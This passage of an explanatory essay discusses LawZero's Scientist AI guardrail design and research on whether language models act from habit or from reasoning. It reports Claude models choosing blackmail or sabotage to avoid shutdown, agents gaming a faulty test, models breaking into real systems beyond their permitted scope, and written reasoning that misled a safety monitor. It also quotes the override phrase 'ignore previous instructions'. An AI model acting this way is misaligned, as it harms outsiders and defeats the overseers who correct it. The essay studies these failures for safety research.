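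This blocks one way preferences can enter beliefs. Suppose roadworks have cut the bridge's expected utility to 5.8, and the courier gets its estimate of the ford's risk from a separate forecaster. If r is the forecast chance of ruining the parcel, the ford's expected utility is 10 − 30r, so the courier takes the bridge whenever r is above 0.14. If developers reward the forecaster whenever a parcel arrives intact, training will favour forecasts above 0.14 because they make the courier avoid the ford, even though the ford ruined only 10% of parcels in past records. The forecaster will then overestimate the ford's risk because the developers prefer intact parcels.

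Under consequence-invariant training, the forecaster's score depends only on the records. With a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, a forecast of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325, compared with 0.362 for a forecast of 0.2. Training therefore favours 0.1, whatever the courier does with the forecast.

The rule excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people approve of, and any reinforcement learning that rewards the Predictor for completing tasks or bringing about a preferred state of the world. Developers also can't select the saved version whose forecasts were most accurate after release, because a version could do well by making its forecasts come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

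Developers may record what happened after a release and train a new Predictor on the larger dataset. But they also have to keep consequences out of their own decisions. A company that dropped every Predictor whose forecasts upset its customers would be selecting for pleasing forecasts, even if each training run followed the rule.

Banning explicit rewards might not remove every tendency to steer outcomes, so Bengio and colleagues add a symmetry condition. If future outcomes that were equally likely beforehand are swapped and the past is left unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike.

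They illustrate the condition with a marker that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. If the Predictor announces any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. A Predictor could therefore be perfectly accurate and still steer the marker to +5, by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. A symmetric Predictor can't do this. If it announces 3/4 at −2, it must announce 1/4 at +2, which pushes the marker away from +5. But it could still steer the marker towards 0, because that behaviour is symmetric.

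Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have this symmetry, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make asymmetric errors. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the ban on explicit rewards is an open question.

### The guardrail

The Predictor only returns probabilities. Separate code, called the *scaffold*, decides what to release or do by following explicit rules that people can audit. Before releasing a prediction q, the scaffold asks the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event H if it releases q and if it releases nothing. The designers choose H. The *log-odds* of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the scaffold withholds the prediction if

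log-odds(H | release q) − log-odds(H | release nothing) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers also choose. The table uses a threshold of 0.5. The toxin question comes from LawZero, which gives a 30% chance that answering it causes harm, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Question | Chance of harm without an answer | Chance of harm with an answer | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
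| Will it rain in Montreal? | 1% | 1.01% | 0.01 | release |
| Will this recipe produce a deadly toxin? | 1% | 30% | 3.75 | withhold |
| A question about an unlikely harm | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | withhold |
| A question about a likely harm | 50% | 60% | 0.41 | release |

The last two rows show a weakness of using log-odds alone. The scaffold withholds an answer that raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points but releases one that raises it by 10. Designers could add a separate limit on the absolute increase in risk. The rule also assumes that saying nothing is the cautious option, which would be false if the answer were an urgent medical warning.

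Small risks can also accumulate. A hundred answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.05 would all pass the check on individual answers, but if their effects added up, they would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the period of use. They have to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within this limit, because the first check doesn't guarantee it.

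### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe in total. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step t:

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The two quantities on the right are defined over bands of Predictors with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under random initialisation. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a trillion is initially dangerous in every band, and training can multiply this share by at most a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

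The proof only applies these two limits to each band and averages over the bands. The result's usefulness depends on whether R_shell and C_bad are small, and nobody can currently calculate either.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gradually harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours Predictors with such coordinated errors. Training could favour them only through an accidental correlation with something it does reward, such as accuracy.

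But the 10,000 errors might have a single cause. If one Predictor in a thousand had failed to learn that slow manipulation is harmful, that gap could cause all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would be nearer to 10⁻³. Bengio and colleagues present their figure only as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors would be more common if the relevant errors could vary widely without changing the loss much. They also argue that a systematic misunderstanding would usually produce contradictions elsewhere that training penalises, such as conflicting answers to two wordings of the same question. This argument is more convincing for crude misunderstandings than for subtle ones.

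A simpler result does not use C_bad or R_shell. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe. The theorem is meant to cover the Predictors produced earlier in training, before they get close to the posterior.

Both results measure danger by the posterior's own estimates, so even a perfectly honest Predictor may underestimate a hazard if the dataset contains too little evidence about it. The argument also assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the dataset to steer the Predictor's conclusions.

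Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to hidden goals that arise within the Predictor. They exclude deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, interactions between several Predictors, the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor, and errors caused by a lack of data or computing power.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking an AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. If asked to forecast an election in that world, the AI couldn't choose its forecast to change the result. The forecast could still be wrong about the real election if people heard it.

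A traffic forecast shows the difficulty. Suppose it gives a probability q of a jam on the bridge, and drivers who hear it stay away, so the actual chance is 0.9 − 0.8q. Without the forecast, the chance is 0.9, but if the forecaster announces 0.9, it drops to 0.18.

The 2026 design treats the release of a forecast as an action whose effects the Predictor can also predict. The scaffold looks for a value that stays accurate once people have heard it:

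q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

Here "do" means that the scaffold itself sets the released value, so the value isn't evidence about earlier events. For the bridge, solving q = 0.9 − 0.8q gives q = 0.5.

Some forecasts have several values that would stay accurate once released. If people hear that a bank is very likely to fail, they may withdraw enough money to make it fail, but if they hear that it is safe, they may leave their money in. Failure probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 could both be accurate, so the scaffold can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Bengio and colleagues have it choose by an explicit rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no value would stay accurate, the scaffold can pick one that comes close.

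This keeps the choice out of the Predictor, but whoever writes the scaffold's rules still decides, in effect, whether the forecast saves the bank. That is better than a hidden preference because other people can read the rules and object to them.

### Goals that the Predictor has to represent

A Predictor with no concept of goals couldn't explain the ferry company's advertisement. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor must model people who plan and deceive, but they distinguish modelling an agent from being one. They intend the labels to help maintain this distinction. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives a record that somebody wrote those words, so it has no reason to obey them.

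Yudkowsky argued that a faithful imitation of a person must contain that person's reasoning about consequences. Scientist AI isn't meant to imitate anyone, but its designers also want it to predict whatever language models can. They point out that a user could ask it for the probability of each possible next word in a text. The user could then write in the voice of someone with dangerous goals by repeatedly picking words according to those probabilities. The resulting text could be manipulative even though the Predictor was honest at every step, and the guardrail would have to prevent this.

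The Predictor might also contain reasoning that never appears in its answers. Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk by including the Explainer's stated reasons in the calculation, so that a plausible but irrelevant explanation would increase the loss. They admit this only partly solves the problem, because some internal beliefs may not be expressible in words.

Arbital also raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable machine must reason about consequences internally, for example when choosing which thoughts to pursue. The Explainer makes similar choices when it selects statements to consider. These choices are supposed to make its answer more accurate, not to influence the outside world. The theorem relies on training to preserve this distinction, and experiments would have to show whether training does so in a very capable system.

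The labels are another weak point. If the software mistakenly recorded the ferry company's claim as a fact, the probability that the bridge is open would fall from 0.8 to 0 and stay there, however many drivers said it was open. Labelling nearly everything as a claim avoids such errors, but it leaves the Predictor with few confirmed facts for learning the difference between "the bridge is open" and "people say the bridge is open". Bengio and colleagues respond by requiring the Explainer to consider whether a claim is true whenever it explains why someone made it. They say what the labelling must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. Their design also rules out starting from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned from unlabelled text.

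### Adding a planner

The Predictor supplies only the beliefs of an agent that keeps beliefs and preferences separate. A short program could supply the rest by querying the Predictor for the probability of each outcome on each of the courier's routes and applying the expected utility rule. The resulting agent could again choose harmful means that its designers never considered.

A planner also weakens the argument that harm requires coordinated errors, because its search can find the errors and combine them. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If a planner generates 100,000 harmful plans, the guardrail will approve about ten, and the planner will choose one of those if it scores higher than every safe plan. A guardrail that rarely fails on ordinary questions could therefore fail often when a planner searches for plans it will accept.

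Without a planner, Scientist AI is safer but less useful, a trade-off Yudkowsky expected. Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can still search databases, run simulations and use other tools, as long as the code that directs these activities has explicit goals and the Predictor doesn't learn from their effects on the world. This preserves much of the usefulness by letting the system reason about consequences outside the Predictor, but their theorem doesn't apply there.

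LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, since the honesty that makes the Predictor accurate also makes deception unlikely. Yudkowsky's trade-off is between safety and usefulness. A perfectly accurate Predictor could still be much less useful than an agent, and companies might prefer the agent. Using the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents partly avoids this problem, because it adds safety to systems people already want to use. But the guardrail still has to judge plans from capable agents, which may have learned what it accepts.

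### Correctable systems built from predictors

Other proposals use predictors to build *corrigible* systems, which let people correct them or switch them off. In these designs, an ordinary program calls the predictor when it needs an answer, and people can stop the program at any time. A predictor that has no preferences about the outside world has no reason to prevent people from stopping it.

*FAQ*, a forum post, calls such a system *goal agnostic*. The system's preferences, if it has any, concern only how it turns inputs into outputs, and a random sample of its behaviour is extremely unlikely to be that of a dangerous agent. The second condition rules out a machine that can be switched between a harmless program and a malicious one, since that machine also has no fixed goal. The post compares a language model trained only on text prediction to a switch with an enormous number of positions,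 almost none of them malicious.

The goal-agnostic proposal allows imitation, so a user can prompt the model to continue the moves of an excellent chess player, and the model then acts as if it wanted to win. With Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues try to remove imitation by asking the model what is true instead of what someone would write. Scientist AI should be better for judging a risk that most writers have misunderstood. The goal-agnostic approach already works with existing language models, although developers usually train those further with reinforcement learning, which can give them goals that prediction alone would not.

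The post answers the objection about usefulness by noting that people rarely write down exactly what they want. An agent that strongly pursues a badly written goal will often do something useless as well as dangerous. A good predictor of human text has learned what people usually mean, so it can fill in the gaps in a request. The post estimates a chance of about 70% that some roughly goal-agnostic design can provide useful capabilities far beyond human ability.

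The author also accepts that a user can turn a goal-agnostic predictor into a dangerous agent with the wrong prompt. The safety of such a system therefore depends on who writes the prompts, much as Scientist AI's safety depends on who writes the scaffold. Prompting for actions that accompany success would also repeat the decision transformer's mistake of counting on luck. Scientist AI's "do" questions are designed to avoid that mistake because they are about what an action would cause.

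### Experiments and plans up to December 2026

In late November 2026, the publications listed on LawZero's *Research* page included one experiment and no prototype of Scientist AI. The experiment tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed a text, the researchers disturbed its internal activity at one sentence, either by blanking out some of it or by adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Some training methods blank out activity in the same way, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to tell that it is in training, which might let it behave differently once training ended. The experiment is relevant to the risks that Scientist AI is meant to avoid, but it doesn't test the design.

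Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' actions when the estimated risk is too high. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero wants to attach this guardrail to existing models and may work with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

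The first guardrail may not meet all the theorem's conditions. Bengio and colleagues think experiments with a language model retrained on labelled data could provide useful evidence, but in their safety argument they assume a Predictor that has learned from labelled data alone.

They also suggest ways to test their assumptions. To check the labels, researchers could ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or a claim about it, and see whether the answers differ as they should. To check that dangerous Predictors are rare, they could train many Predictors from different random starting points and look for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the assumption, but finding none would not establish it, because dangerous Predictors could be far too rare to appear in any practical number of training runs and still be much more common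 than the argument allows.

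## Language models: learned responses or reasoning about consequences

Scientist AI would leave every decision to code outside the Predictor. Most language model agents have no such division. Developers train one network to predict text, then train it further with rewards for answers people approve of or tasks it completes. The same weights produce the agent's forecasts, its statements about what matters and its actions, all as text.

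Suppose a language model replaces the courier's planner. When someone asks about the ford, the model may estimate a 10% chance of ruining the parcel, write that a ruined parcel is far worse than a late one, and then output the command to take the ford. No formula computes the command from the estimate and the value judgment, so researchers have to test whether the model's actions follow from its forecasts and values.

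### The agent that ran past the coin

An older experiment shows how hard such tests are to interpret. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

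The agent may have learned the wrong goal and wanted to reach the end of the level, or it may have learned a habit of moving right when it saw a level. Either would have earned full reward in training. The agent's skill doesn't show which explanation is correct, since Chapman's Blockhead copied unfamiliar stacks of blocks without forecasting anything.

The agent also had a *critic*, a second output that estimated how much reward would follow from each position. Training used these estimates to improve the agent's moves. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin didn't discernibly change them. Langosco and colleagues then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the agent ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the agent's moves didn't follow even its own critic's estimates.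 This fits a habit of moving right, although the agent could also have preferred to be as far right as possible, without the critic's values reflecting that preference.

Outcome devaluation could distinguish the two readings if an experimenter could tell the agent that the end of the level had become worthless. But the CoinRun agent sees only the screen, so it can't be told this and, like the Sokoban network, would look habitual under either reading.

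More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. These agents may have learned a preference for coins, or just a better response, such as moving towards anything that looks like a coin.

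### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, which suggests a more general test. In the paper's main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares steps left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. An experimenter can change where the cheese tends to be, which changes the value of each square to the mouse, or change how slippery the ice is, which changes where each step is likely to take it.

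| | Chance of cheese, stepping right | Chance of cheese, stepping left |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese in the left square with probability 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that knows about either change and still steps right doesn't count as an agent. By this criterion, a trained policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent either, but the training process that produced it is. This fits the CoinRun result, where retraining with coins in new places produced a different policy.

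A language model's weights are usually fixed during use, but an experimenter can use the prompt to describe a change in the model's situation. If the model then changes its action appropriately, it has adapted without retraining. This is good evidence that the description influenced the action, but weaker evidence that the model predicted any outcomes. A model trained on many stories about closed bridges might produce "take the ford" as a stock response to the word "closed". The most informative tests therefore describe changes for which the stock response would be wrong.

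### Working out the right choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, compared what a language model worked out with what it then did. The model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could from a set of buttons with unknown average payoffs. The researchers told it to use a standard rule that adds a bonus to each button's average payoff so far and picks the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons the model has rarely tried. If one button has averaged 0.5 and has a bonus of 0.3, and another has averaged 0.2 with a bonus of 0.9, the rule picks the second.

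Over 64 such games, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. When the researchers started the games with every button tried once, the model did almost as well as the rule, so it had trouble mainly when the right button was one it hadn't tried.

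A smaller version with 2 billion parameters behaved more like an animal with a habit. If the record of past presses repeated one button many times, the smaller model chose that button 96% of the time, even when the button gave poor rewards. The larger model did so only 14% of the time. This tendency resembles the theory of Miller and his co-authors, in which repeating an action strengthens it, regardless of the outcome. Training the smaller model with rewards also weakened the tendency, from 70% to 35% when the record contained few repetitions.

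Gemma 2 is far less capable than the models of late 2026, and newer studies have more mixed results. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single hidden number, representing how likely the model thinks something is, can predict both its answers and its decisions across many prompts. It found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of this number, especially for highly capable models. But *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents moving around simple text-based grids often had more reliable information about their situation and the value of their options than their moves reflected.

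Okcu and colleagues also took the reasoning that a model had written for one decision and inserted it into another. When they made the model act, its action matched the transplanted reasoning. Editing the network's internal activity during the reasoning gave them much less control. Written reasoning can therefore cause an action and isn't always an explanation added afterwards. However, a model could act on the conclusion of a text without using the forecasts that led up to it.

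A model's statement of its goals may be no more reliable than its calculations. *Technical Report* (2025) studied goal drift in agents that managed simulated share portfolios. It switched the agents' assigned goal, for example between maximising profits and minimising emissions. Afterwards, agents that no longer stated their assigned goal almost always stated a mixture of the two. Such an answer could describe a new preference, or it could summarise the instructions and trades in the agent's context.

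### Measuring how far a model pursues its goal

A model may fail because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't use a skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by testing each skill alone and calculating how well a model would do if it used all of them fully. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score).

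In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it could measure only roughly. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and its measuring skill would let it reach 17 cm. The model then gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with three to five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but it didn't, and it built a poor tower as a result.

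The missing measurements could come from a weak preference for tall towers, a competing preference for finishing quickly, or a habit of giving short answers, which training often rewards. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that counting measurements can't distinguish habit from deliberation, because a model that measures a block many times may be stuck in a loop.

They also made a rough attempt at devaluation by adding a line to one model's instructions saying that its answer didn't matter, so why bother. Its performance fell, most clearly with five blocks. Encouragement improved its performance, though not to the level its skills allowed. The model's behaviour therefore changed with the stated value of the outcome, but it could have been responding to the tone alone, because careless work tends to follow phrases like "why bother" in ordinary text.

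*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version closer to the rat experiments. Researchers train a language model agent to earn a reward with a particular response. They then devalue the outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is no longer worth anything. The paper warns that a model can solve such a simple task in many ways, so researchers should also intervene on the agent's inner workings.

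Another test is whether irrelevant cues change an agent's behaviour, because cues trigger habits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped well when its surroundings changed in ways that left the task equally difficult, and when it had to achieve an intermediate goal first. But it was influenced by things that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task. Rats similarly work less for a food that has lost its value but still respond to a signal associated with that food.

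### Training on reasons

If a model has learned only what to do in particular situations, its training should help most in similar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In their fictional test cases, an AI with a strong goal could protect itself or the goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often each copy took the harmful option.

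| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasons for refusing | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, a person faced the dilemma and Claude advised them, whereas in the test Claude itself had to act. Training on this advice still worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test, and it produced better results on a broader audit. The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. The rate of harmful choices rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step that rewrote each answer to fit Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

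The models that chose blackmail were already reasoning about consequences, at least in what they wrote. One wrote that being shut down would end its ability to serve its goal, so it needed to prevent the shutdown. This makes it harder to conclude that the refusals taught a habit and the advice taught a reasoned choice. After the advice training, a model in the same situation listed five options and rejected blackmail because it was manipulative and the company had the right to decide. These new reasons concern which means are acceptable, and they would apply even if blackmail were sure to work.

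A language model's beliefs may also affect its actions more directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, which together cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers think such texts work partly by changing what the model predicts an AI will do. If a model acts by continuing a text as its main character would, its prediction of the character's behaviour determines its action, much as a decision transformer does whatever it predicts would accompany success. The model's belief about what "Claude" is like then influences its actions without any evaluation of outcomes.

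In the test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 also made harmful choices more often when the story gave the AI a different name, even though the name didn't change the consequences of sabotage.

One could test whether a refusal depends on its reasons by presenting a case where those reasons no longer apply. Suppose the engineer has agreed to receive a threatening message as part of a security drill, and the model has good evidence of this. A model that refuses because threats coerce people should now be willing to send the message, while a model with a habit of refusing anything that looks like blackmail should still decline.

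### Cheating that carries over

Behaviour can also spread to new tasks without anyone teaching reasons for it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected code, 33% broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty.

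Vaid found that one sentence in the teams' instructions explained the difference. It promised acceptance for any code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. This looks like reasoning about consequences, because the sentence gives the result of passing the tests, and an agent that wants its code accepted has a reason to act on that.

Other results look more like imitation. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing a cheat rejected did little to prevent cheating, though it should have discouraged agents that were reasoning about acceptance. Still, agents may have expected honest code to be rejected too, since it failed the faulty test. Seeing a cheat rejected would then tell them little about which choice was better.

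The cheating carried over to new tasks, just as the effect of the advice training did. So a behaviour that spreads this widely need not depend on good reasons, or on any at all. The agents might have acquired a general tendency to copy shortcuts, or a belief that whoever set the tasks cared only about passing tests. Telling them otherwise could correct the belief, but changing the tendency would probably require more training.

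### Real break-ins during simulated exercises

The same difficulty arose outside the laboratory in 2026, when four Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Each model was asked to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered three of the incidents and attributed them largely to false beliefs, because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation.

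In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and conceded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It had since edited the evidence the models saw and rerun them from points in the original records. The most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. In some reruns, the researchers added signs that the system was real, just before the model committed to this plan. This raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

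Suppose the model maximizes expected utility, and assigns 10 to finishing the exercise and −H to harming an outsider. If p is the probability that the target is real, the model should continue as long as 10 is greater than p × H. If the new evidence raised p from 0.1 to 0.6 and the model carried on, H must be less than about 17. The model never uploaded the package by its original route when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Taking p as 1 in that case, H must be more than 10. On this reading, the model treats harming an outsider as only a little worse than failing the exercise, and the fault lies in its preferences.

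But the model's actions may barely have depended on p. The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three steps came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The intervening steps gave the model no reason to think the rule had changed, so its behavior resembles a habit more than a calculation of consequences.

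Some evidence also suggests that the model's preferences distorted its beliefs. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's output clearly identified the systems as real after only 1% of its actions. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the original model had been told that it was offline and the copies had not. The model's estimates of the probability that the target was real are harder to defend. It first gave a questioner a figure of 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead at 5%, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence.

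The other models responded differently to similar edits. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. A third, unreleased research model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was a replica. The table shows how often each model carried on in the reruns.

| Model | Edit | Carried on before edit | Carried on after edit |
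|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm prohibition from the operator | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | Its own reasoning made to say the target is real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Research model | Its own reasoning made to say the target is simulated | 94.5% | 100% |

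Opus 4.7 acted as if it mattered whether it had permission, but not whether the target was real. This suggests that it falsely believed it had permission, although it hardly ever checked, and always conceded that it lacked permission when a questioner pressed it. The research model's actions depended heavily on what it had written about the target. But in that text it had tended towards the conclusion that let it continue, so correcting one false belief might not have been enough to stop it. In other reruns, when the research model saw only clear evidence that a target was real, it left that target alone and looked for another that might be simulated.

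The models' written reasoning also misled an automated monitor. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about a simulation, but about half when the researchers removed those claims. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study from November 2026, found that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in their initial training. A model's visible text may therefore not be enough to establish what it believed.

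In simulated versions of the exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. The test therefore can't show what they would do if they wrongly concluded that a real system was simulated.

Anthropic has since expanded a kind of training in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Rewarding a model for giving up could teach it to respect limits, or to stop whenever a task looks impossible. Researchers could test which it had learned by giving it a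 task that looks impossible but has a permitted solution, and seeing whether it gives up.
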